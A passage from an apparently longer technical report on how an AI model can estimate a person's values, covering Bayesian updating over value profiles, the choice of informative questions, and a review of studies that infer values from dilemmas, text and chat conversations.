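| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 50% | 25% |
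| Ratings only | 13% | 47% | 40% |
| Choices only, if she isn't short of money | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| Both, if she isn't short of money | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| Both, if she is short of money | 13% | 56% | 31% |
| Both, if there is a 50% chance that she is | 19% | 59% | 22% |

If she could afford to turn down the shifts, her choices alone almost rule out that she mostly puts caring first. If she was short of money, the same ratings and choices make it about five times as likely that she does. An assistant that ignored the possibility that she needed the money would be far too confident that she didn't mean what she said.

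The conflict between her ratings and her choices is also evidence about her circumstances. The assistant put the chance that she was short of money at 50% before seeing her answers and about 64% afterwards, because this combination is more common among people who are short of money.

A written reason can therefore give information about the bias in a person's choices, as well as name a value. If the receptionist explains that she took the shifts to pay her rent, the assistant should raise its probability that she mostly puts caring first from 22% towards 31%. But someone who mostly wanted the money might give the same explanation, so the assistant should stop short of 31% unless it has other evidence about her finances.

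## How should an estimate change after a few answers, and what should be asked next?

When the receptionist explained that she took the shifts to pay her rent, the assistant adjusted its existing estimate. It has to do this after every answer in a conversation, and it can also choose the next question. A case with only three possible profiles is small enough to work through by hand.

### Three answers, step by step

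Let *d* describe how the receptionist weighs her friend against the rule. It is −1 if she puts the rule first, 0 if she gives them equal weight, and +1 if she puts her friend first. Suppose surveys give these profiles prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The assistant describes a dilemma in which the friend's need and the rule are about equally strong, and she says which she would choose. The likelihood is:

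chance of choosing the friend = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*d*))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The formula gives her a 12% chance of choosing the friend if she puts the rule first, 50% if she is balanced, and 88% if she puts her friend first.

Suppose she chooses the friend. The assistant multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that answer, which gives 0.03, 0.25 and 0.22. These add up to 0.50, so it divides each by 0.50 to get the posterior. It then does the same with each new answer.

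| Answers so far | Rule first | Balanced | Friend first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Friend | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Friend, friend | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Friend, friend, rule | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The first answer makes it unlikely that she puts the rule first, but it doesn't change the probability that she is balanced. A balanced person would choose the friend half the time, and the assistant had already put the chance of that answer at one half.

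The third answer has a large effect because balanced people are more likely to give mixed answers. Someone balanced has a 25% chance of choosing the friend in one dilemma and the rule in the next (0.5 × 0.5), compared with about 10% for someone who leans strongly either way (0.88 × 0.12). The order of the answers makes no difference, so the assistant shouldn't give the last one extra weight unless it has reason to think she has changed her mind.

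Mixed answers can also come from someone with definite views. The receptionist might always bend a rule for a sick friend but never for a curious one. None of the three profiles describes her, so the assistant would call her balanced and predict her next choice badly. If her answers differ, the assistant should check whether the dilemmas also differed.

### What remains of the prior

Now suppose the assistant starts from a prior for hospital staff that leans towards rules, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The mean of *d* is then −0.35 instead of 0. After the same two "friend" answers, the probabilities are 0.03, 0.57 and 0.39, and the mean is 0.36. With the original prior, the mean after two answers is 0.59, so the two estimates, which began 0.35 apart, are still about 0.23 apart.

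From the same answers, the assistant would also conclude that she most probably puts her friend first under one prior and is most probably balanced under the other. She would have to choose the friend six times in a row to bring the means within 0.1 of each other, and even someone who really puts her friend first would do that only 47% of the time.

Each "friend" answer multiplies the odds of "friend first" against "balanced" by 1.76 (0.88 divided by 0.50), whatever the prior. Those odds start at 1 to 2 with the original prior and 2 to 9 with the staff prior, so the odds with the original prior stay 2.25 times as high. The probabilities converge only because both eventually approach 1.

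The prior therefore still affects the estimate after a short conversation, and a developer can't count on the person's answers to correct a careless prior. The staff prior puts the group's average half a standard deviation from the general one. If group membership explains 10% of the variance in a value, only about one group in nine should be at least that far from the average in either direction, so the assistant would need good survey evidence before using such a prior.

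### How much noise to assume

The 2 in the formula is the noise parameter. The higher it is, the more closely people's answers follow their values, and at 0 everyone answers at random. The table shows how the assistant's conclusions change with this parameter when the assistant starts from the original prior.

| Noise parameter | How often a friend-first person chooses the friend | Probability of "friend first" after two "friend" answers | Probability after a third answer, for the rule |
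| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.06 |

An assistant that sets the parameter at 4 almost rules out "friend first" after one contrary answer, even though she might have misread the question. At 0.5, it learns very little from anything she says.

We can't tell from her few answers which value of the parameter is right, because careless answers look the same as a weak preference. Other people's answers to repeated questions are a better guide. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people chose between two patients who needed a kidney and saw some of the same pairs again in later sessions. For certain pairs, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. With the parameter at 2, a friend-first person's answer differs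 from her usual choice 12% of the time, so 2 is plausible, at least for dilemmas about as hard as those.

### Two wordings of one question

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that, once the profile is known, one answer doesn't help predict the next. This is false if the assistant asks "Would you look up the result for her?" and then "If she begged you, would you check her record?" The receptionist will probably repeat her first answer. A misunderstanding of the first question, or a wish to sound kind, will carry over to the second.

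If her second answer is certain to repeat the first, it adds no information, and the probability of "friend first" should stay at 0.44. An assistant that counts both answers as separate evidence will raise it to 0.60. After ten wordings of the same question, it would be 99% sure.

Most pairs of questions fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she simply repeats herself and a 20% chance that she considers the question afresh. The likelihood of two "friend" answers is then:

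*p* × (0.8 + 0.2 × *p*)

where *p* is the chance that someone with a given profile chooses the friend. This puts the probability of "friend first" at 0.46, barely above the 0.44 from a single answer.

Questions that sound different can also have this problem. The receptionist's answers to three dilemmas about the same friend may all reflect how she feels about that friend, just as her answers to five questions about Friday shifts may all reflect her rent.

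### Learning from eight answers

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the same kind of update to real people's answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A typical session has 13 scenarios. The characters include doctors, criminals, pregnant women and pets, and some pedestrians are crossing on a red light.

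The model describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people spared are young and how many are passengers. Each person has a weight for every feature. The model adds up the weighted features of each outcome and puts the difference between the two totals into the S-shaped formula from the receptionist's example.

Eight answers can't determine 18 weights, so Kim and colleagues made the model hierarchical. It estimates the group's average weights, their spread and their correlations from everyone's answers together.

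To test this hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from a pool of 10,000. They fitted the model to each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. They compared it with two models that gave everybody the same weights and one that estimated each person's weights separately. The hierarchical model's accuracy rose consistently as the sample grew. The separate estimates didn't improve, because each used only that person's own choices. They treat the hierarchical model's advantage over the separate estimates as the gain from using information about the group, and its advantage over the shared-weight models as the gain from allowing for individual differences.

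This is good evidence that other people's data make eight answers more useful. But the experiment varied the number of people and kept the number of answers at eight, so a developer can't tell from it how much an assistant would learn from three. It also tested the weights only on more dilemmas of the same kind. Kim and colleagues suggest trying them in other settings, which matters for the receptionist because choosing to spare passengers over pedestrians is weak evidence of how someone treats a friend at work.

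Kim and colleagues also examined 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States and found that people took longer over choices that were close to even under the model. Hesitation might therefore be evidence that someone finds the options nearly equal, but it would be weak evidence in a chat, where a slow reply may only mean that the person was interrupted.

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, doubted that all visitors to a game-like website take it seriously. She fitted the model instead to data from a German experiment in which 201 people responded to dilemmas in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The model predicted 82% of choices. Its accuracy improved when Sivill changed the prior to let people differ more from one another than Kim and colleagues had assumed.

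Sivill also gave each driver a personal prior, halfway between the group's average weights and the driver's ratings of general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Accuracy rose to 85.5%, which suggests that stated values can improve the starting point for interpreting choices. However, the result varied a lot between splits of the data. The drivers also rated the statements after making their choices, so they may have matched their ratings to those choices. An assistant that asks about principles before any dilemma might gain less accuracy.

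Simulated people make it easier to test whether a prior still helps when its shape is wrong, because their true weights are known. In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) simulated populations whose weights followed a bell curve or were skewed to various degrees. They gave one model a prior with the correct averages and correlations but had it assume a bell curve for every population. That model always predicted choices better than one that used only the person's own eight answers, even when the weights were skewed.

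On the skewed populations, though, a neural network trained on the answers of up to 2,000 other simulated people was even more accurate overall. It had no distinctive accuracy, because it used no answers from the person whose choices it was predicting. Further training on that person's eight answers made no significant difference.

### Which question to ask

With only a few questions available, the assistant should ask those that will tell it most. Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

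entropy = −(sum over profiles of *p* × log₂ *p*)

where *p* is now the probability of each profile. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the original prior of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Expected information gain is the amount by which a question should reduce this, averaged over the possible answers:

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

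*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who showed in 1956 how to compare experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge. For the balanced dilemma, either answer reduces the entropy from 1.5 to about 1.26 bits, so the expected gain is 0.24 bits. Six such dilemmas could provide at most 1.4 bits in total, less than the assistant's initial uncertainty.

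Some dilemmas are much less useful. Suppose the friend's phone is dead and she wants to call a taxi from a phone reserved for staff. Nearly everyone would let her. We can represent this by replacing 2*d* with 2*d* + 4 inside the exponent's bracket. Now 88% of rule-first people, 98% of balanced people and nearly all friend-first people choose the friend, and the expected gain falls to 0.04 bits.

After a refusal, the probability that she puts the rule first would rise from 0.25 to 0.76, but the assistant should expect a refusal only 4% of the time.

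*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) points out that expected information gain is also the mutual information between the answer and what the researcher wants to know. That gives a second way to calculate it:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the profile were known

The gain is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24 bits for the balanced dilemma and 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 bits for the staff phone. The second term matters because an answer can be hard to predict without being informative. If a question is so confusing that everybody guesses, the uncertainty about the answer is a full bit, but knowing the person's values wouldn't reduce it, so the gain is zero.

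This may partly explain why information gain works well with real people. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes it as the standard criterion for choosing preference questions, and cites a comparison in which information gain learned faster than volume removal, an older criterion, and produced questions that were easier to answer.

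The best question changes as the conversation goes on. After two "friend" answers, the main uncertainty is whether the receptionist puts her friend first or is balanced. Another balanced dilemma would yield 0.14 bits, while one that slightly favours the rule (2*d* − 1 in the bracket) would yield slightly more, 0.16. The assistant could do this by making the friend a little less anxious about the result, for example.

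Avoiding bad questions matters more, and that requires knowing how most people would answer. If the assistant mistakes the staff-phone case for a balanced dilemma, one "friend" answer will raise its probability of "friend first" from 0.25 to 0.44, when it should rise only to 0.26. Developers can prevent this by trying the dilemmas on a sample of people first.

### When choosing questions backfires

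In active learning, a system uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Keswani and colleagues tested active learning against random questioning, using simulated people who each compared 5 to 50 pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each case had 3 to 15 features. The researchers then checked how often the inferred weights gave the right answer to 1,000 new comparisons.

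Two active methods of choosing questions did better than random questions, as long as the simulated people kept the same weights. One method chose the pair that was hardest to separate under its current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, chose questions by expected information gain.

The advantage often disappeared when those weights changed partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. If people kept only the feature they cared about most after ten comparisons, it was ahead of random questions again within another ten. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. They kept choosing questions to refine an estimate of the person's old values.

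Active learning can also lose its advantage over random questions when it assumes the wrong model of how people decide. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed if-then rules, such as favouring any patient over 50 whatever their exact age, while the learning system assumed a weighted sum. When there were few features, active learning was no better than random questions, and could be worse. It also lost much of its lead when people cared about features that the system didn't know about. The receptionist's fear of losing her job might be such a feature.

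The effect of noise depended on its source. In one simulation, people had fixed weights but sometimes gave the wrong answer, mostly when the options were close. The Bayesian method handled this well, and even with a lot of noise it did better than random questions after about 20 comparisons. In another simulation, people's weights varied from one question to the next around a personal average, and active learning gave almost no advantage. Many people's weights shifted between daily sessions in the kidney study, so an assistant shouldn't assume that all inconsistency is carelessness.

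These results come from simulations, and Keswani and colleagues say the next step is to test both kinds of question on real people. The receptionist's case involves few considerations and little time for her values to change, which favours active learning. But some of active learning's gains appeared only after 20 or 30 comparisons, far more than she is likely to answer.

Random questions are also a weak baseline for active learning. Keswani and colleagues did not compare active learning with a fixed set of questions that had been informative about earlier people, but they suggest doing so. For a conversation of four or five questions, such a set might work nearly as well, and developers could check every dilemma in advance. Having a language model invent questions during the conversation raises further problems.

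### Letting people say they can't decide

So far the receptionist has had to choose one side or the other. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that forcing a choice can distort the estimate, because someone torn between two strong commitments may have no real answer to give. They examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

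Flanigan and Si then simulated people who used a shortcut when they couldn't decide. Some tossed a coin, some followed their single most important consideration, and some favoured whoever was most like themselves. A system that took all these answers at face value misjudged the weights by 14–24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were usually good, losing at most 2.6% of the available benefit on average, but they lost between 17% and 39% in the worst cases. Errors in an assistant's advice might therefore go unnoticed until the receptionist faces an unusual dilemma.

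Allowing "I can't decide" as an answer avoided the distortion and made learning faster. In one typical setting, the error in the weights (out of a maximum of 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, while with forced choices it was still 0.16 after 100. Asking people whether they were torn or didn't care made almost no further difference.

The same thing can happen in the three-profile example. Suppose 40% of balanced people would say they can't decide, but only 10% of people with a strong leaning would. If the receptionist says she can't decide, the probability that she is balanced rises from 0.50 to 0.80. If she were instead forced to choose in two dilemmas and gave one answer each way, it would rise only to 0.70.

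These figures assume that people say they can't decide only when that is true. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that some may say it to avoid the effort of choosing. If 30% of people with a strong leaning would also say it, the probability rises only to 0.57. The assistant could ask what makes the choice hard, which would also show whether its list of values is missing something.

### When to stop

In one experiment, Flanigan and Si stopped asking once the estimated weights had barely changed for five questions in a row. That is reasonable in a simulation, but it would waste five questions in a short conversation. An estimate can also stop changing because the questions are bad.

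A better test is whether another answer could change the advice. Suppose the assistant bases its advice on the most probable profile. The table shows how often that profile would be right if the assistant stopped now, and how often after two more balanced dilemmas. It uses the original prior and assumes the receptionist has chosen the friend every time so far.

| "Friend" answers so far | Right if it stops now | Right after two more questions |
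| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 72% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% |
| 4 | 83% | 86% |

The assistant has to look at least two questions ahead. At the start, no single answer to a balanced dilemma would change its best guess, because "balanced" stays at 50% either way, so if it considered only the next question, it would never ask anything. After four "friend" answers, only two "rule" answers in a row would change that guess, and the expected improvement is about three percentage points.

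Three points might be worth two questions if the receptionist could lose her job by opening the record, but not if she is deciding whether to lend her friend a staff umbrella. Each question also adds to the risk that she quits before the end. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), the 22 people who quit early had been asked 8.3 questions on average. The standard deviation was 11.2, so probably most left sooner than that and a few lasted much longer.

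The assistant should therefore stop when no likely pair of further answers would change its advice, or when the expected improvement is too small to justify the receptionist's time. It should also stop as soon as she wants to stop, even if several profiles are still plausible.

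## What can be read from ordinary conversation?

Before the assistant asks its first question, the receptionist may already have told it who her friend is, why the result can't wait, and what happened the last time somebody at the hospital opened a record. These remarks are evidence too, and they take her no extra time. But they are harder to use than answers to a set question, because she chose the topics and other people will have chosen different ones.

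### From a remark to a probability

The assistant first has to find a passage that relates to a value, then judge whether the passage supports or opposes that value and how strongly. Someone who supposes that hospitals need some rules and someone who has never broken a rule at work both support conformity, but to very different degrees.

The assistant then has to estimate how likely people with different value profiles are to make the same remark. Suppose the receptionist mentions that she once gave up a week's holiday to look after her friend. As before, the assistant starts with probabilities of 25% that she puts the rule first, 50% that she is balanced and 25% that she puts her friend first. If 5% of rule-first people, 10% of balanced people and 20% of friend-first people would mention something similar, the probability of "friend first" rises to 44% and "rule first" falls to 11%.

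These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Developers can test a set question on a thousand people, but they can't do that with a remark only one person has made. The story is also her own account of a past choice, so self-flattery and her circumstances at the time could both bias it.

Now suppose she never mentions doing anything for her friend. By the same figures, 95%, 90% and 80% of people with the three profiles wouldn't mention it either, so the probability of "friend first" falls only from 25% to 23%. Silence is weak evidence because most people leave most things out of a conversation, including things they care about.

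Silence is stronger evidence when the person had a good opportunity to speak. If the assistant had asked what the two friends do for each other, perhaps 40%, 60% and 80% of people in the three groups would have described a sacrifice like this one. Not mentioning one would then cut the probability of "friend first" to about 13%.

### Counting words and interpreting passages

Older tools for measuring values in text count words from a list for each value. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) show how this can fail in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, using a passage about school. The writer is pleased by a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam, but a tool called the Personal Values Dictionary finds no sign that the writer values achievement. It counts "friendly" and "goal", although they describe the pupil at the next desk, and it counts "money" towards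 power, although the passage only says that the writer picked some up.

Their own method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, uses language models to interpret the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo first turns each section into short statements that make sense on their own, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A smaller model, trained for the purpose, then judges whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it:

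score of a statement = probability that it supports the value − probability that it opposes the value

If the model gives these as 80% and 5%, the score is 0.75. If the statement is irrelevant or neutral, the value stays unmeasured instead of getting a low score. A person's score for a value is the average across all relevant statements.

This score measures the model's confidence in the direction, not how strongly the person feels. A mild remark that clearly favours rules could score as high as a passionate one. Averaging also hides how much evidence there is, since one statement that scores 0.9 gives the same result as thirty that average 0.9. An assistant using these scores would need to shrink an estimate from one statement much further towards the prior mean than one from thirty.

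The trained model judged relevance correctly for 90% of 200 test items and direction for 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. But those items came from a collection of psychological questionnaires, whose writers, unlike people describing their day, try to make each statement express one thing clearly.

Ye and colleagues also applied the method to 791 blogs. In 86.6% of 48,888 cases, the score of a single statement pointed in the same direction as the blogger's overall score for that value. They take this as evidence that the method is stable, but it doesn't show that the method can tell bloggers apart. If all the bloggers were the same, each supporting kindness in 87% of the relevant statements, the agreement for kindness would still be 87%.

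The comparison with word counting was not encouraging either. For the four higher-order values, correlations between the two methods' scores for the same value ranged from .04 to .09. With 791 blogs, chance typically produces correlations of about .04 in either direction. Ye and colleagues count these results as support for their method because the signs are mostly what Schwartz's theory predicts. But correlations this small mean that at least one of the methods, possibly word counting, measures something quite different from the bloggers' values. Researchers would need the bloggers' own questionnaire answers to find out which, and the validation didn't include them.

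The average score for conformity was about −0.4 for both men and women, so on balance the bloggers' statements opposed it. Bloggers may dislike conforming, but people may also write about rules mainly when the rules get in their way. The receptionist might follow many rules without comment and complain about the one that stops her from helping her friend.

### Readers disagree about the same text

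Judging which values a passage expresses is also hard for people. For *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from X, out of a set of 5,211, after training and a short test. They rated each post for all nineteen of Schwartz's narrower values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6. One post was a reminder that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for other people's welfare and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

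For each post, Epstein and colleagues correlated two people's rankings of the nineteen values, and the average correlation was only .20. Most values get a 0, so a small difference in scores can change the ranking a lot. If two people each see a trace of one value in a post, but not the same one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree on the other seventeen. The comparisons between methods are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

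| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without extra training | .165 |
| Another person | .201 |
| The average of the other raters | .260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts that people largely agreed about | .294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | .334 |

Epstein and colleagues used 25 extra ratings from each person to correct GPT-4o's predictions, with a separate model for each value. They chose the 25 questions using a smaller study in which 51 people all rated the same 30 posts. They analyzed those ratings statistically to find the main patterns of disagreement, and for each pattern they picked the combination of post and value that showed it most clearly.

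About three quarters of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning what people in general see in a post, and the rest from the personal ratings. Twenty-five ratings are also too many for a short conversation, though an assistant that talks to someone regularly could collect them gradually.

*Whose Values?* measures which values a reader sees in a post, not which values the writer holds. For the receptionist, the personal adjustment would therefore mostly help to score how far each option serves a value. She might see refusing to open the record as disloyal, or as what a dependable friend does for someone whose privacy is at risk. Caring and dependability were among the three values with the largest gaps between an individual rater's score and the average of the other raters, at 1.6 and 1.5 points. The gap for rule conformity was 1.2 points.

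People's own values may also affect which values they see in what others write. For eight of the nineteen values, including personal security and achievement, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. So if the receptionist describes a colleague as ambitious, that may be weak evidence about her own ambition.

In a smaller study, *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five people labelled the values in 50 explanations from the Dutch energy consultation that Liscio and colleagues analysed. Their agreement was barely better than chance. The researchers then gave an 8-billion-parameter model examples of how each person labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of a text. With ten examples, the model's average accuracy in predicting that person's value labels rose from .22 to .35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Examples of only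 one kind of label gave no reliable improvement. The ten examples included the person's other labels for the same text whose value labels the model was predicting, which an assistant wouldn't normally have.

### Values that models mistake for one another

Some errors follow a pattern, so a developer can correct for them. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten basic values. The models were asked to rank the three values that best fitted each text. Across 20 models, the first choice was right 68% of the time, and the right value was among the three 89% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 86% right on its first choice.

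The texts were probably clearer than ordinary talk, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only those that two other models had labelled identically. Even so, when two people labelled each text independently, they chose the same value only 62% of the time.

About half of the models' errors were confusions between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as their general tendency to choose certain labels would produce. Many of the confusions went mainly one way. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They also mistook conformity for security in 16.5% of cases, and security for conformity in 1.9%.

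Both mistakes could mislead an assistant about the receptionist. Suppose she says that every patient's record deserves the same protection. That is a universalist reason for refusing her friend, but a model that classifies it as benevolence might count it as evidence that she puts the people close to her first. If she says she follows the rule because it's the rule, a model might infer that she is afraid of losing her job.

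The assistant can allow for this by treating each label as noisy evidence. If the two values are equally common in what people say and the others are ruled out, a "benevolence" label is correct about 73% of the time (81.8 ÷ (81.8 + 29.5), where 81.8 is the percentage of benevolence texts the models recognised), and a "universalism" label about 94% of the time. The assistant should therefore move its estimate further after a "universalism" label than after a "benevolence" one.

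Developers would have to measure these error rates for their own model. One of the 20 models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mislabeled universalism as benevolence 80% of the time, while Gemma made most of the common mistakes relatively rarely. The errors don't cancel out when an assistant adds up many labels. Across all 20 models, the labels overstated the share of texts about openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated the share about conservation by 3.0 points, so more conversation would not by itself correct the profile.

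### A month of chat

Recognising a value in a text is only part of estimating how much the person cares about it. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) compared a model's estimates with people's own questionnaire answers, using their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). They mainly wanted to learn how people react to such estimates, not to measure accuracy as precisely as possible.

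Twenty people in their twenties chatted with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and played a close friend. They talked about work, food, games, family and whatever else came up. On average, each person sent 159 messages in eight or nine sessions over 24 days and spent 3.3 hours chatting.

Day's basic instructions didn't mention values, but before each session another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the person's earlier messages and planned Day's approach. One version of Gemini's instructions included looking for the person's core motivations, fears and values, so the conversations may have revealed more than small talk usually does.

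Participants also filled in the 57-item PVQ-RR. Gemini then predicted each person's 57 answers using only the chats, and gave its confidence and supporting evidence for each. On average, 30.1% of its predictions matched the person's answers exactly and 63.6% were within one point on the six-point scale. Yun and colleagues report a rank correlation of about .58 between the estimated and self-reported values.

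Accuracy varied a lot between values; the table gives some examples. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes larger errors more. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humility | 29% | 59% | .48 |
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | .41 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 30% | 57% | .37 |
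| Benevolence–caring | 48% | 76% | .33 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 38% | 79% | .24 |
| Conformity–rules | 14% | 57% | .12 |
| Security–societal | 21% | 54% | .08 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38% | 75% | .01 |

The average kappa across all nineteen values is about .25. Each figure rests on only about 60 answers, so small differences between values may be due to chance. Still, conformity–rules had the fewest exact matches, which is discouraging for the receptionist.

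Being within one point is a poor test of accuracy. For self-direction in thought, three quarters of Gemini's answers were within one point of the participants' own, yet its agreement with them was no better than chance. This can happen when nearly everyone gives a similar high rating. A program that always answered 5 would be within a point of everyone who answered 4, 5 or 6.

The correlation of .58 has a similar problem, because guessing the average profile would also produce a positive correlation, possibly a higher one. Yun and colleagues didn't test that guess against the questionnaires, and they don't explain how they combined the 20 people's scores, so we can't infer distinctive accuracy from the figure.

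Gemini's answers were also about as consistent as people's own, with a median alpha of .78 compared with .72. This consistency doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because a model that forms one impression of someone and repeats it for all three questions about a value will be very consistent. For dependability, Gemini's alpha was .83 and the participants' was .48.

### Errors in the estimates

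One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. Gemini gave it 2, on the grounds that he didn't really think about the subject, but it had just never come up in the conversation. Another participant rated being wealthy 5, and Gemini gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab for lunch. He asked why the kebab was related to wealth.

In other cases, Gemini linked something real about the person to the wrong value. After a woman joked about being embarrassed to exist, Gemini gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed, but she had given herself a 3 because she doesn't much care what others think of her. One man liked to provoke interesting reactions from the chatbot, and Gemini interpreted this as a wish to control people.

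Gemini sometimes combined scattered remarks successfully. One participant had talked about strategy games, the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and Gemini correctly gave him a 5 for national security. He was impressed that it hadn't mistaken his concern for mindless patriotism.

Part of the problem with subjects a person doesn't mention is that the instructions required a score for every question. The prompt in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) has the same drawback, because it asks for a score on each of five traits from a single response and has no option for missing evidence. When someone hasn't mentioned a subject, the estimate should stay near the prior mean and keep a wide range.

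*Value Faces* (2026) uses a better instruction. Its models rate each value from 1 to 5 in one conversation at a time, but mark it "no data" if the conversation has no evidence about it. They may give a 1 only if the person actively rejects the value or acts against it. Across 245 conversations, the ratings of 12 models differed by an average of 0.84 points. That is fairly close agreement, but it doesn't show that the models were right about the people, because they could share the same mistakes.

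### When the explanation is convincing

Participants in the VAPT study also compared two charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on Gemini's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better, and five preferred Gemini's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and that Gemini's more definite answers were closer to the truth.

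A person may therefore prefer Gemini's chart because their questionnaire answers were inaccurate, or because they found the chart flattering.

In another part of the study, people rated from 1 to 6 how much AI-written answers to personal questions sounded like them. Answers based on a month of chat averaged 4.83, and those based only on the person's nineteen questionnaire scores averaged 4.62. Answers from a persona with random values still averaged 3.70, so people can see much of themselves in answers that have nothing to do with them. The ratings also reflected writing style as well as content, and the chat-based answers could copy a person's style.

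Gemini's explanations made it harder to check its estimates. When the man who cared about national security read that he didn't think about the subject, he began to agree, despite his own earlier answer. Others reread the questions after seeing Gemini's reasons and decided they had first misunderstood them. They may have been right, but people can be persuaded by a fluent explanation even when it is wrong.

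If an assistant tells the receptionist, "You clearly put loyalty first, because you gave up your holiday," and then asks whether that's correct, her yes is weak evidence. The assistant would learn more by describing a new conflict and letting her answer before it offered any interpretation.

### One short conversation

A month of chat gives an assistant much more to learn from than a few exchanges would. Five messages would be about 3% of what the average VAPT participant wrote, and they would cover few subjects. Only 6% of the topics in the VAPT chats concerned culture, so if topics came up at random, a five-topic conversation would have a 72% chance of not including culture. The assistant would then have little evidence about how much the person values tradition, one of the values that Gemini underestimated.

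The closest evidence comes from research on personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a language model held a guided conversation with each participant and scored them on the "Big Five" traits, such as conscientiousness and extraversion. Its scores had correlations of .38 to .58 with scores from a 50-item questionnaire, depending on the trait. The paper cites correlations of .29 to .33 in earlier research using Facebook posts, and suggests that conversation does better because the model can ask about unclear answers. The studies also differed in their participants and models, so the comparison can't show how much the follow-up questions helped.

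If each of these correlations compares people on a single trait, a shared ranking of the traits can't inflate it, so it is more informative than the .58 in the VAPT study. Correlations of .38 to .58 would reduce the typical error in predicting a person's questionnaire score by about 8% to 19%. Knowing the person's country reduces it less, but even with these correlations most of the uncertainty remains.

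Participants rated the conversation and the questionnaire as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although the two gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. Participants' accuracy ratings therefore can't replace a comparison with other measures.

The personality results may not apply to values. People can show how talkative or anxious they are while discussing almost anything, but the receptionist reveals how she weighs friends against rules only when the two conflict. A search found no test that inferred people's values from one short conversation and compared the results with their questionnaire scores.

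Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Several hundred people could complete the PVQ-RR and, on another day, discuss an ordinary problem with an assistant for five or ten messages. Researchers would then check whether the assistant's estimates of each person's values are more accurate than the average profile and a prior based on survey data. For half of the participants, they could replace the ordinary conversation with a few direct questions about conflicts between values, to find out which approach gives better estimates from the same number of messages.

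## Do language models update and ask as the theory requires?

A few direct questions would help only if the assistant used the answers well. Bayes' rule determines how much each answer should change the estimate, and expected information gain identifies the best next question. A language model doesn't calculate either one unless a developer makes it do so. It generates a reply from the text of the conversation, and the reply may not reflect all the evidence in that text.

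Researchers have mostly tested whether language models update and ask as the theory requires by using tasks about flights, films and guessing games. They set the hidden preferences in these tasks, so they can compare a model's answers with an exact calculation. They can't do this for the receptionist, whose preferences aren't known in advance.

### Choosing flights for a stranger

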